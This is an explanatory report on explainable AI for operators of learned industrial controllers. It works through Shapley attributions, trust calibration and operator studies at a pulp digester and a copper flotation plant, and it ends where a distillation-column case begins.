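# Explanations for operators of learned control systems: trust, diagnosis and tuning

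## Operators, learned controllers and the kinds of explanation

A learned controller is software that runs physical equipment using a rule learned from data or trial and error, rather than one written by an engineer. Learned controllers have run the cooling plants of large buildings, and related models forecast faults in factories or propose manoeuvres to air traffic controllers. All of these systems are still supervised by human operators, who monitor a running plant, building or airspace and can intervene in it. Operators work alongside domain experts, such as process engineers and facility managers, who know the process well but may not know any machine learning.

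Operators have to decide when to rely on the software, find out why it did something odd, and correct it when it keeps going wrong. Explainable AI (XAI) is a research field that tries to help them by showing why a model produced a given output. European law and aviation guidance add further requirements. Whether an explanation helps depends on whether it is true to the model, whether the operator understands it, and whether the operator then acts better. People often confuse these three conditions, but meeting one is little evidence that the other two are met.

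### Who controls what in a cooling plant

A chilled-water plant, such as one that cools a university campus, shows how many people can be involved in running one machine. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes the plant as two loops of water that exchange heat but never mix. Chilled water picks up heat from the building's air and carries it to a chiller, a large refrigeration machine. The chiller passes the heat to the condenser loop, which carries it to cooling towers outside, where evaporation releases it.

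Local loops form the lowest level of the control system. Each has a setpoint, the target value it is meant to hold, such as 8 °C for the water leaving a chiller. A loop usually uses a PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller, which compares the sensor reading with the setpoint and adjusts the equipment to close the gap, in this case by changing the compressor's speed. The controller does not assess whether 8 °C is a sensible target.

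A supervisory controller makes that choice, picking the setpoints and deciding which machines run. In most plants, it is a set of hand-written rules called the Sequence of Operations (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*). For protection, an alarm calls the operator when a reading leaves its normal band, and an interlock stops or blocks a machine regardless of what any controller commands. The operator can override the controllers by changing a setpoint, switching a controller off or running equipment by hand.

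A learned controller normally takes over only the supervisory job. In the system that Luo and colleagues built at DeepMind and Google, it recommended setpoints for the existing loops to track. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that it also handed control back to the Sequence of Operations when it had no safe action available. The building management system, the software that runs the whole plant, checked every action and could change it before it reached the equipment. An operator who sees a compressor behaving strangely may therefore be seeing the effect of a badly adjusted PID loop, a safety check that changed a command, or a choice by the learned controller. Even an accurate explanation of the learned controller covers only the last of these.

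### From a written rule to a learned one

Engineers can read a Sequence of Operations line by line. Its weakness is that the possible combinations of setpoints are vast and the best one shifts with weather, load and the condition of the machines, so nobody can write down good rules for every case. Reinforcement learning replaces the writing with trial and error. Its vocabulary is small, and the system of Luo and colleagues gives each term a concrete meaning:

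- The state is what the controller observes: 50 sensor measurements, such as temperatures, flow rates and whether each machine is on, recorded every five minutes.
- The action is what it can set: 12 values, made up of setpoints and on/off commands.
- The reward is the score for each step: the energy the plant used in those five minutes, with a minus sign.
- The policy is the rule that maps each state to an action.

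Training looks for a policy with a high return, the sum of future rewards. In the standard form later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight on future rewards falls. In a rare case of explainability influencing the objective itself, Luo and colleagues weighted all rewards equally and summed them over a fixed period, partly because facility managers find a fixed period easier to understand.

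The reward covered only energy use, while comfort and equipment limits were constraints. The policy gives no weight to anything left out of both. If neither reflects the fact that frequent starts wear out a chiller, training does not discourage them. Such an omission causes bias, meaning an error that recurs in one direction or in one kind of situation. Bias can also come from a faulty sensor or from the training data. In *XAI for Operations in the Process Industry*, Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues (2021) warn of models that pass their tests because of an unnoticed bias in the data and then fail in the plant.

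A learned controller can also pick up faults from its simulator. Trial and error on a live plant is slow and risky, so developers usually train on a simulated one. Guo and Barooah (2025), in *A Central Chilled Water Plant Model for Designing Learning-Based Controllers*, took a widely used chiller model and cut its cooling-water flow to a tenth of normal. The model predicted return water at 90 °C, although anything above 48.9 °C can damage pipes and towers. It had no upper limit on how much heat the condenser could transfer. A controller trained on this model would never encounter a building warming up because of low flow, so it would miss the experience that should teach it to keep the flow up.

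Many learned models in industry work in advisory mode, which means they forecast a fault or estimate a quantity that no instrument measures continuously, and a person decides what to do. Operators tested such forecasts at a pulp digester and a copper flotation plant. In closed loop, the controller's actions go to the equipment without anyone approving each one. Kotriwala and colleagues, most of whom work at the automation company ABB, expected advice to remain the main industrial use. The two modes call for different explanations. Operators can check a forecast by waiting to see whether the fault occurs, unless someone acts on the warning first. A control action is harder to check because it changes what happens next, so nobody sees what the alternative would have done.

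### Four kinds of explanation

Take an invented supervisory rule for the temperature of the chilled water, in °C, with outdoor temperature $T$ in °C and occupancy $O$ in per cent:

$$\text{setpoint} = 10 - 0.1\,(T - 25) - 0.02\,(O - 50)$$

On a day at 35 °C with the building 80% full, the setpoint is 10 − 1.0 − 0.6 = 8.4 °C.

This rule is readable by design, as are short decision trees and small sets of if-then rules. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argue that a simple model is its own best explanation. Faithfulness is the accuracy with which an explanation describes what the model computes, and here it is perfect because the model and the explanation are the same object. Butt and Schäfer (2024), in *Why Reinforcement Learning in Energy Systems Needs Explanations*, give the usual objection that transparent models often perform worse than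 opaque ones. How much worse has to be determined for each plant. Models also become harder to read as they grow, and few people could hold a linear rule with 50 inputs in their heads.

If the controller is a neural network, developers can train a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex one. Suppose the invented rule were hidden inside such a network and a surrogate summarized it as "8.5 °C when it is at least 30 °C outside and the building is at least 60% full, otherwise 10 °C". With the building 80% full, the surrogate is off by 0.1 °C when it is 35 °C outside, but by 1 °C when it is 29 °C outside, where the true setpoint is 9 °C and the surrogate gives 10 °C. A local surrogate avoids some of this error by imitating the network only near the current state. LIME, a popular method, generates variations on the current input, weights them by their closeness to it and fits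 a linear model to the network's outputs. The resulting explanation may not hold an hour later, because conditions may have changed.

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for one output. If the output is a temperature, it might attribute a number of degrees to the weather and a number to the people in the building. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP is the best-known version.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the controller to give another output. For example, with the building 80% full, the setpoint would have been 9.0 °C if it had been 29 °C outside. People who ask why something happened usually have a particular alternative in mind, as Sanneman and Shah (2022) note in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI*, drawing on research on human explanation. Operators may also want a second kind of counterfactual, which describes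 what would have happened to the building at a setpoint of 9.0 °C. Answering this requires a model of the plant, because the rule only gives the setpoint, and errors in the model can make the answer wrong.

### The Shapley value, worked by hand

SHAP borrows a formula from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among players. The players here are the inputs:

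$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the full set of inputs, $C$ is any group of them that leaves out input $i$, and $v(C)$ is the expected output when only the inputs in $C$ are available. The bracket is the change in expected output when input $i$ is added to $C$. The fraction in front weights each change so that the sum is the average over every order in which the inputs could be added.

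The two inputs can be added in two orders, and each order counts for half. A missing input is replaced by its average, taken here as 25 °C for outdoor temperature and 50% for occupancy. The expected setpoint is 10.0 with neither input, 9.0 with outdoor temperature alone, 9.4 with occupancy alone and 8.4 with both. Outdoor temperature moves the setpoint from 10.0 to 9.0 when it is added first and from 9.4 to 8.4 when it is added second, so its share is −1.0. The same calculation gives −0.6 for occupancy. The shares add up to −1.6, the full difference between the average setpoint of 10.0 and today's 8.4.

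The Shapley formula is appealing because it is the only way of dividing a total among inputs that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, inputs with identical effects get identical shares, an input with no effect gets zero, and the shares for a weighted mix of two models are the same mix of their separate shares. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) sets out this result.

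The uniqueness holds only after someone has decided what a missing input means. Replacing a missing input with its average assumes that weather and occupancy are unrelated. Suppose instead that hot days are busy, so that occupancy averages 65% when it is 35 °C outside, and the outdoor temperature averages 30 °C when the building is 80% full. Each input then helps predict the other.

| Inputs available | Expected setpoint, inputs unrelated | Expected setpoint, hot days busier |
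|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Outdoor temperature | 9.0 | 8.7 |
| Occupancy | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| Both | 8.4 | 8.4 |

The shares in the right-hand column come to −0.9 and −0.7, so the explanation has changed even though the rule and the day are the same. Researchers disagree about which version is better. Treating inputs as unrelated guarantees that an input the model never uses gets no credit, but it also feeds the model combinations that never occur, such as a full building at three in the morning. Beechey and colleagues mainly use the version that accounts for the correlations between inputs. An operator who sees only two coloured bars cannot tell which version produced them.

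Neither version shows whether 8.4 °C was a good choice. Colder water makes it easier to hold room temperatures, as *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, but the chiller generally uses more power to make it. Perhaps 9.0 °C would have kept everyone comfortable for less power, but the shares would look the same. They would also look the same if the outdoor sensor hung in direct sun and read 35 °C on a 30 °C day. The correct setpoint under the rule would then be 8.9 °C, but the attribution would still assign a full degree to the weather, because it accurately describes how the controller used the wrong reading. A domain expert might catch the error from the bars, but only by already knowing where the sensor hangs.

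An operator also can't tell from the shares what the plant will do next, such as whether the chillers can reach 8.4 °C. Beechey and colleagues distinguish explaining an agent's behaviour from explaining its outcomes, and argue that earlier Shapley work on reinforcement learning did not clearly separate the two. In their example, a self-driving car turns right because a road sign points right, although the road to the left is exactly as long. The sign therefore affects which way the car turns but not the length of the journey.

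### Trust, reliance and awareness

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) gave the definition of trust that most later work on operators uses. Trust is a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is what the person does with the system, whether they follow it, check it, override it or switch it off. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, because an operator who trusts a controller may still lack the time to engage it.

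Calibrated trust matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust, and they call the corresponding failures of reliance misuse and disuse. In a case of misuse, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground after its crew had followed a broken navigation system for 24 hours. In a case of disuse, paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Kotriwala and colleagues report that plant operators are known to switch off model-predictive control, which calculates its moves from a model of the process, once they lose confidence in it, and they expect unexplained machine learning to fare no better. Good calibration also means trusting each of a system's functions according to how well the system performs it, which Lee and See call functional specificity. For example, if a cooling controller chooses water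 temperatures well but is poor at deciding when to start and stop chillers, an operator with this kind of trust accepts its temperatures but checks its starts and stops.

Other authors use these terms differently. Zhong, Goh and Woo's review for air traffic control, *Heading Toward Trusted ATCO-AI Systems*, also cites a definition of trust as willingness to act on a computer's advice, which is much closer to reliance. It describes calibrated trust as a match between the trust a person expects to have and the trust they have after using the tool. A person could meet that standard and still misjudge the tool both times. Lee and See's definition is more useful for judging explanations because it ties trust to the machine's real performance. It also rules out the common XAI research goal of raising trust for its own sake, because a good explanation of a poor controller should lower trust in it.

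Operators need to know about the plant as well as the controller. Situation awareness, as the engineer Mica Endsley defines it, has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what will come next. Sanneman and Shah sort explanations into three matching levels: what the system did, why it did it, and what it will do next or would do if things changed. An operator of the cooling plant might be told that the setpoint fell to 8.4 °C, that heat and occupancy drove it down, and that it will rise again when the offices empty. Feature attribution addresses the second level, why the system acted. Sanneman and Shah point out that working out the third level from the second often takes calculations that people cannot do by hand in the time they have.

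### Measuring an explanation

Developers can evaluate explanations in some ways without human participants. They can test a surrogate by comparing its outputs with the model's over many states. They can test an attribution by altering the inputs it ranks highest and checking whether the output changes more than when they alter the others. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) calls the resulting scores machine-side metrics. The scores depend heavily on which states developers test. The two-line surrogate above would score well on a year of mild days but badly on the warm, busy afternoons when an operator is most likely to consult it.

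Forward simulation tests understanding by asking someone to predict what the model will do, given the explanation. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) scores an explanation by whether an evaluator who has it can predict the model's behaviour in unseen states. The paper acknowledges that an explanation stating a few simple behaviours may be easier to confirm than one describing a broad policy, so the score needs to be paired with a measure of informativeness.

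*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people's understanding improves steadily as explanations become more faithful. In the study, 200 people learned to predict how a simulated AI would classify a curve from the stretch of it that the explanation highlighted. The highlight overlapped the stretch that determined the classification by 100, 85, 70 or 55%. Predictions were worse at 70% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85 and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlights, only some participants did well, and some who predicted accurately described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using. The task was deliberately artificial so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Plant operators have a lot of prior knowledge, which could fill the gaps in a flawed explanation or make a wrong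 one look plausible.

Satisfaction scales, on which people rate how clear or helpful they found an explanation, are easier to use, but they can miss whether the explanation improved people's decisions. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people practise choosing the best age to claim a US pension. A third got useful explanations, a third got empty ones that restated what was already on the screen, and a third got none. People rated the useful and empty explanations as equally satisfying, but those given useful ones made smaller errors in a later test. Compared with people given no explanation, they earned significantly more bonus money, but their errors were not significantly smaller. Baer and colleagues found that self-ratings tracked real understanding only when the explanations were fully correct, which operators can seldom check.

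Understanding an explanation does not guarantee better work. An operator who has memorised the invented rule can predict every setpoint and still fail to notice that the sensor is in the sun. How quickly people can understand an explanation also matters. Kotriwala and colleagues note that plant operators often have to respond quickly, while process engineers can take longer, and that they knew of only one XAI publication that measured this time. To test awareness during the work, Sanneman and Shah recommend Endsley's method of freezing a simulation at random moments and asking what is going on.

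Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, argue for judging explanations by how well person and machine perform together on the real task. In a cooling plant, that would mean measuring energy used, hours outside the comfort range and time taken to find a fault. Plant owners care about these results, but they are the hardest to trace to an explanation, because a good controller or a skilled operator can produce good results without one. The design of the trial matters as much as the measure, because an operator who accepts everything gets a perfect score if the controller never makes a mistake during the test.

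## A pulp digester and a copper flotation plant: operators test explained forecasts

From 2022 to 2025, a European research project called EXPLAIN built explained forecasts for heavy industry and tested them with plant operators. The automation company ABB coordinated the project's fifteen partners from Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands. Two of the test sites were a pulp digester owned by the forestry company Södra and a copper flotation plant owned by the mining company Boliden.

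The model at each site predicted one measurement and did not change or recommend any settings. Operators had to decide whether to believe the forecast, which appeared as a curve on a screen.

### Why slow plants need forecasts

A digester cooks wood chips in a hot alkaline liquid to dissolve lignin, the substance that binds wood fibres together. Operators try to keep the pulp's Kappa number, a measure of its remaining lignin, near a target. They can change the alkali dose or the H-factor, a number that combines cooking time and temperature.

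In flotation, operators add chemicals called reagents to a slurry of ground ore and water. The reagents make copper minerals stick to air bubbles, which carry them to the surface as froth. Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, call the forecast quantity copper concentration in one place and copper recovery in another. Concentration is the share of the product that is copper, while recovery is the share of the ore's copper that ends up in the product.

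Both processes respond slowly. Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, the companion paper, describe them by their time constant, which measures how fast a process reacts to a change in its input. For the simplest kind of process, the response to a single adjustment is

$$y(t) = K\,(1 - e^{-t/\tau})$$

Here $y(t)$ is the change after time $t$, $K$ is the final change, and $\tau$ is the time constant. Suppose a digester has a time constant of three hours, and an extra dose of alkali will eventually lower Kappa by 4 units. After one hour Kappa has fallen by only 1.1 units, and after three hours by 2.5. An operator who judges the dose by the first hour will think it too small, add more and overshoot. *EXplainable AI Interfaces with (and for) Expert Operators* (Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that adjustments to the real digester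 typically take several hours to show an effect.

Operators already have ways of coping with the delay. *Design of an Ecological Visual Analytics Interface for Operators of Time-Constant Processes* (Zohrevandi, Brorsson and colleagues, 2023) reports that pulp operators do not fully trust settings prescribed by simulated control models, because no simulation covers every outside disturbance. The operators compare the present situation with records of periods when the plant ran steadily. They will therefore judge any new forecast against a method they know and can check for themselves.

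### How the network produces its weights

Both forecasts came from a Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural network trained on each plant's historical data. In *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2019), Lim, Arık and colleagues designed it to forecast many time steps ahead and to produce its own measures of which inputs matter. They argued that SHAP and LIME, in their usual form, suit time series poorly because these methods ignore the order of events.

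The network accepts measurements known only up to the present, such as sensor readings, and values known in advance, such as the date. It turns each input at each time step into a vector of the same length. A part called the variable selection network then decides how much of each vector to let through:

$$v_t = \text{softmax}\bigl(\text{GRN}(\Xi_t, c_s)\bigr), \qquad \tilde{\xi}_t = \sum_j v_t^{(j)}\,\tilde{\xi}_t^{(j)}$$

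$\Xi_t$ is all the inputs at time $t$ joined into one vector, and $c_s$ summarizes facts that never change, such as which machine the data come from. GRN, a gated residual network, is a small subnetwork that gives each input a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The network then multiplies each input's processed vector, $\tilde{\xi}_t^{(j)}$, by the input's weight and adds up the results. If recent Kappa, temperature and alkali had scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights would be 67%, 24% and 9%.

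These weights have no sign or units, so an operator who sees a weight of 24% for the temperature cannot tell whether the temperature raised or lowered the forecast, or by how much. A Shapley share could show, for example, that the temperature lowered the forecast by half a unit of Kappa.

The blended vectors next pass through a recurrent network, which processes them in order, and then through an attention layer, which lets the forecast draw on any earlier moment. Attention compares a query vector $Q$ for the step being forecast with a key vector $K$ for each available step and converts the matches into weights:

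$$A(Q,K) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. An ordinary transformer runs several such comparisons in parallel, each with its own content, so no single set of weights describes the result. Lim and colleagues made the parallel comparisons share their content and averaged their weights, which leaves one weight per time step. A high weight on the reading from two hours ago means that the network drew heavily on that moment. Because the inputs have already been blended by then, the weight belongs to the moment as a whole and not to any one sensor.

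The network uses both sets of weights, so they are faithful in a narrow sense. But they do not measure how the forecast would change if a sensor reading changed, because later layers can amplify or cancel what the selection step lets through. Neither of the 2024 papers reports a test of this. The papers also do not give the size of the forecast errors, so readers cannot tell how much trust the forecasts deserved.

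The researchers displayed the results on a dashboard with four views. The first plotted the forecast, and the second showed how precise earlier forecasts had been by dividing the range of values into intervals. The third was a matrix of the sensors' importance weights. The fourth let operators call up any sensor's history along with the attention scores.

### Fourteen operators and a sheet of paper

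Eight flotation operators and six digester operators tried the dashboard on site. None had seen it before, and their knowledge of machine learning varied. For safety, they worked in a separate room, on a system not connected to the process. Each session had one operator and two facilitators.

The facilitators revealed one part of the dashboard at a time and asked the operator to say aloud what it showed before anyone explained it. An introduction would have hidden many of the misunderstandings. Operators then compared the parts. The facilitators asked interview questions throughout, and at the end the operators answered a five-point questionnaire, whose scores neither paper reports.

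The session also included a forward simulation test. A facilitator covered an unseen forecast with a piece of paper and left the explanations visible. The operator pointed to where they expected the hidden curve to go and said by how many units they expected the value to rise or fall.

Most operators did not use the explanations. Brorsson and colleagues report that 2 of 7 digester operators and 2 of 6 flotation operators relied on the importance weights and attention scores. These group sizes do not match the six and eight people who took part, and the paper does not account for the difference. The four who used the explanations had shown a better grasp of them than the others earlier in the session. The others checked the sensors they watch every day and predicted where the process was heading, as they would have in the control room.

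That result exposes a weakness in the test. If the model's forecast is good, an operator who ignores the model and predicts the process well will match the forecast anyway. A high score would then reflect process knowledge and be only weak evidence that the explanation helped. Brorsson and colleagues recommend including some forecasts that turned out wrong, so that predicting the plant and predicting the model lead to different answers.

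The test was more useful for finding out what the display lacked. All eight flotation operators struggled to find the information they wanted, and it took several follow-up questions to learn that the interface was missing sensors they normally take into account. A satisfaction scale alone would probably have shown that they were unhappy, but not why.

### What operators took the display to mean

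The most basic misunderstanding was about what the model did. Most participants at both sites thought that it adjusted the important variables by itself to improve the result. A few believed that it acted directly on the plant, by dosing reagents in the flotation process or changing the H-factor in the digester. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the automation that operators already use, which includes functions that calculate the best dose of a liquid and apply it. A new screen with a forecast and a list of important variables looked like another such function.

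In a working control room, an operator who wrongly thinks the model is already correcting a rising Kappa may wait for it to do so. Zhang and colleagues also worry that operators might withhold feedback for fear that it will directly disturb the process. They propose stating clearly on the display what the model can and cannot do.

Operators with less knowledge of AI also commonly read importance as cause, assuming that the highly weighted sensors were the ones that would make the forecast value change. They normally reason this way because their job is to find out which variable is pushing Kappa off target and correct it. The digester operators were therefore puzzled that Kappa was an important input for forecasting Kappa. In a slow process, the latest value is one of the best guides to the next, but it doesn't explain why Kappa is changing.

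Confusing the two can lead an operator to do the wrong thing. Suppose operators add alkali whenever Kappa starts to climb. High doses and high Kappa will then coincide in the plant's records, although alkali lowers Kappa. A model trained on those records can use a large dose to predict high Kappa, and its forecasts will be accurate as long as operators keep doing this. The importance weight for alkali would be large and would accurately reflect how the model makes its forecasts, but an operator who cut the alkali because of it, expecting Kappa to fall, would raise Kappa instead.

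Importance weights can work well for other questions. In another EXPLAIN test, operators at a German power plant rated feature importance as the most helpful part of a dashboard for detecting anomalies. It would help them direct a colleague in the field to the location of the fault, according to the EXPLAIN Project's 2025 guidebook, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*. For that task, the operator needs to know where the readings are abnormal and can leave the cause to the colleague who inspects the equipment.

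Some operators misread the view of past precision, taking its ranges as limits within which Kappa or copper recovery should stay. Control rooms are full of such limits, so a band around a process value looks like a target. The facilitators explained that the ranges showed how far the forecast could be relied on, but participants generally still did not use them to judge it, even though they were the most relevant information on the screen for that purpose. Displaying a forecast's accuracy may therefore not be enough to calibrate operators' trust in it.

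The operators could not see why the flotation model used some of its variables, such as the day of the month, encoded as a number. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such variables may be unsuitable for people with little experience of machine learning. Hiding them would make the display easier to read but would also conceal part of what the model relies on. The day of the month might stand in for a maintenance schedule or a delivery pattern, or its link to the output might be a coincidence in the training data that will not last. People who know the plant are well placed to tell which.

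Operators could still use the importance matrix without fully understanding it, as a guide to which sensors to open first. Brorsson and colleagues found the more detailed attention scores mostly redundant with the matrix.

### Explanations that agree with the operator

Some participants understood the matrix but disagreed with it because the model prioritized sensors they would not have chosen. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the interviews that trust grows when an explanation features the variables operators consider essential, "even if these variables do not align with the model's internal considerations".

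The evidence for this is thin. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with one operator, who said that trust would increase if the dashboard let operators compare variables the way they already do. No session compared a faithful explanation with a more agreeable but less faithful one, so the effect is an interpretation of what people said rather than a measured result.

If the effect is real, it is a reason for caution, because an explanation chosen to match the operator's beliefs would raise trust in good and bad forecasts alike. Zhang and colleagues suggest that operators could judge the forecast better if the matrix mainly showed the sensors they themselves consider important. But a matrix edited to suit operators would keep them from discovering that the model gives no weight to a vital sensor, which may be a fault in the model.

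Operators need their usual sensor readings on the screen to check a forecast independently. A designer can show these readings next to the forecast, labelled as plant data, and put the model's weights in a separate, labelled display. Operators can then use the readings to judge the forecast without being misled about how the model produced it.

Participants also gave grounds for trust that do not have this problem. A few said they would trust the model less if its forecasts were wrong. Others wanted an easy way to give feedback and see its effect.

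### Past cases beside the weights

Another EXPLAIN study reused the digester's data and forecasting model, and built an explanation around the operators' own method. For *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, Zhang, Methnani and colleagues first watched and interviewed ten operators at two Swedish pulp and paper plants. When Kappa drifted, the operators plotted the related variables in one graph and looked back up to eight hours for an obvious cause. If they found none, they searched weeks, months or even a year back for a similar situation and looked at what had worked then.

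The researchers' prototype automated part of that search. It marked a zone from 27 to 32 around the ideal Kappa of 30 and retrieved the five most similar past cases in which Kappa had stayed inside it. Operators could compare the sensor readings in each case with the current ones, and a bar chart showed the importance weights for both.

Five operators tried it in February 2024. All five rated their understanding of the importance weights 6 on a seven-point scale, and four gave the same rating for the past cases. Four said the combination of the two helped them most in understanding the forecast. When asked what had helped them find the right adjustment, three chose the past cases and one chose both. In practice, some relied mainly on the comparison with past cases.

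The high ratings need some discounting because the prototype contained wrong sensor names. The researchers found the error too late to correct it, so they told participants to treat the prototype as a mock-up. People who cannot be sure which sensor a bar refers to can understand the type of chart, but not what the model did with their plant's data.

The researchers call the past cases counterfactuals, but they acknowledge that the prototype did not identify the smallest change that would have produced a better forecast. A past case shows that Kappa stayed on target under similar readings, though copying that day's settings might not work now, because wetter wood or some other unmeasured condition may have been the reason it stayed on target. The operators recognized this and asked for more context, such as timestamps and outside influences, to judge how similar the cases were.

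### A forecast that operators can question

Another aim of EXPLAIN was to have operators correct the models. Hashmati and colleagues worked on this with twelve digester operators, some of whom took part more than once. They interviewed five in the mill's control room, held workshops with six, and had three others evaluate the resulting design.

The interviews covered an earlier interface whose feedback feature had failed. Operators wanted to address the system roughly as they would a colleague, briefly and directly, but without having to be tactful. One suggested that it reply with a question or a proposal. Operators also wanted evidence that somebody used their input, and said they would lose interest if the model did not improve.

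In the workshops, the researchers brought paper sketches that the operators could alter or discard. One sketch asked operators to rate each forecast. Developers could use the ratings as training data, but the operators saw little benefit for themselves. "This type of feedback is only useful for the AI," one said, adding that in the long run it also had to help the people running the process. Another thought that rating forecasts might be fun at first but would become tiresome. The operators also rejected competitive scoring because they were all working towards the same goal.

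The reason is that the operator makes the effort during a shift, while any benefit comes later, may be too small to notice, and goes to everyone. Operators welcomed statistics showing how the model had improved because these made the benefit visible, but the statistics did not make it arrive sooner.

The idea kept through all three workshops was to make the forecast interactive. In the final design, a graph shows the Kappa forecast for the next 90 minutes. An operator can drag in an action, such as a change in the H-factor, or an outside influence, such as moisture in the wood chips, and the system recalculates the curve. The operator sees the predicted effect, and the developers get a record of what the operator thinks the model has overlooked. "Today we guess a lot," said one evaluator, who liked the idea of testing an adjustment before making it.

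Moving from an ordinary Kappa forecast to a "what if" forecast is a larger change than it looks. An ordinary forecast only extends the present course, while a "what if" forecast requires knowledge of what an action will cause. *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems* (Heider, Stegherr and colleagues, 2022) describes four levels of assistance for a planned system at a plastics plant: predicting the result of settings the operator has chosen, suggesting settings, entering them for the operator to confirm, and controlling the process automatically. A "what if" forecast is at the lowest of these levels, and an ordinary forecast is below all four.

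A model trained on historical records may not capture how alkali affects Kappa. If operators have always added alkali when Kappa was rising, dragging extra alkali into the graph could raise the forecast Kappa, even though alkali lowers it. The interactive graph would then repeat the confusion of importance with cause, and more persuasively, because the operator would see the supposed effect on the screen. A short forecast horizon could also hide much of the real effect. In the invented digester with a time constant of three hours, a 90-minute graph would show only 1.6 of the 4 units by which the alkali eventually lowers Kappa. Designers could guard against both errors by checking the graph against real adjustments and marking how much of an effect comes after the graph ends.

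Hashmati and colleagues could not test any of this. The three evaluators each spent about 45 minutes working through invented scenarios on a clickable prototype made with a design tool. Their enthusiasm shows that the idea suits their work, but not that the recalculated forecasts would be right. The researchers also expect these inputs to label the training data, most of which is unlabelled. This works when an operator reports a real condition, such as that the wood is wet today. But an adjustment the operator only imagined has no outcome to learn from, so the system would have to record which actions someone carried out.

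The design offers two other ways to give feedback. Operators can choose between several models that weight their inputs differently, for instance one that does better with moist wood chips and another with dry ones. Developers would gradually replace the models that operators seldom choose. Hashmati and colleagues call this a kind of natural selection, assuming that operators will favour accurate models. But operators might instead favour models that match their own expectations, so developers would need to compare how often each model is chosen with its errors.

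Operators can also comment on a single forecast. They mark a stretch of the curve as higher than expected, lower than expected or as expected, and can attach the sensors concerned and a short note. The system stores the comment with the period and the forecast made at the time, so that colleagues can read it later. The preset options are quick to use, and the note lets operators give reasons that no sensor records.

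### Accurate models, good explanations and slow retraining

By the end of the project, the partners had concluded that developers should evaluate a model's accuracy separately from the quality of its explanations. The EXPLAIN Project notes in its guidebook that developers treat the two as distinct but operators often do not. An operator may judge a forecast by whether its weights look sensible, and so reject an accurate one or accept a poor one. The project recommends achieving solid performance first and considering explainability afterwards. That order makes sense for forecasts, although explanations can also help developers find out why a model performs badly.

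Retraining was an obstacle to the exchange that operators had asked for, because it can take hours or days for complex models. A correction made during one shift may therefore not affect the forecasts until another crew is at work. The interactive graph partly avoids this problem because it recalculates a forecast without retraining the model. The guidebook also warns that feedback can be biased, since operators with different experience may label similar situations differently. It recommends giving more weight to experienced operators and having experts review the feedback. This would filter out some errors, but it could also discount newcomers who notice something that experienced operators no longer see.

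A later dashboard for the flotation plant used several of these ideas, including a list of models, past cases and a band showing the forecast's uncertainty. Operators liked exploring different models but found the overview of sensors more useful. Some struggled with the uncertainty band, as others had with the precision ranges in the first version. Past cases helped in principle, but operators found it confusing to see old trends plotted over current data.

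The project's German partners made a stronger claim in their final report, the EXPLAIN Project's *Erklärbare Künstliche Intelligenz für die Industrie* (2025). Based on tests at a power plant and a rolling mill, they wrote that understandable, interactive explanations significantly increase trust and efficiency. The studies at the digester and the flotation plant cannot support this claim, because none of them compared operators with and without explanations.

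Most of the fourteen experienced operators, at two different plants, thought that a forecasting model was controlling the process, so designers should expect other operators to think so too. The groups were much too small to give reliable rates. Four of 13 operators (31%) used the explanations to predict the hidden forecast, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 9 to 61%, even if those 13 were a random sample of operators. Small groups can also miss problems entirely. A mistake that 15% of operators would make has a one in ten chance of never appearing among fourteen people, and a six in ten chance among three. None of the studies measured whether operators with the forecasts kept Kappa steadier or recovered more copper.

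## A distillation column run by reinforcement learning

On a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a learned controller sets two valves that operators used to adjust by hand. It adjusts the process, as operators at the digester mistakenly thought their forecasting model did. It chooses the valve positions directly, whereas the cooling controller described earlier chose setpoints for other loops to track.

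The plant makes synthetic rubber and belongs to ENEOS Materials, which was part of the chemical company JSR until April 2022. The automation company Yokogawa developed the algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Almost everything public about the results comes from these companies. The fullest description of the handover, Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, is a Yokogawa-sponsored report from the company's 2026 user conference. ENEOS Materials' staff have also given accounts, but Yokogawa published them.

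### Two valves every 15 minutes

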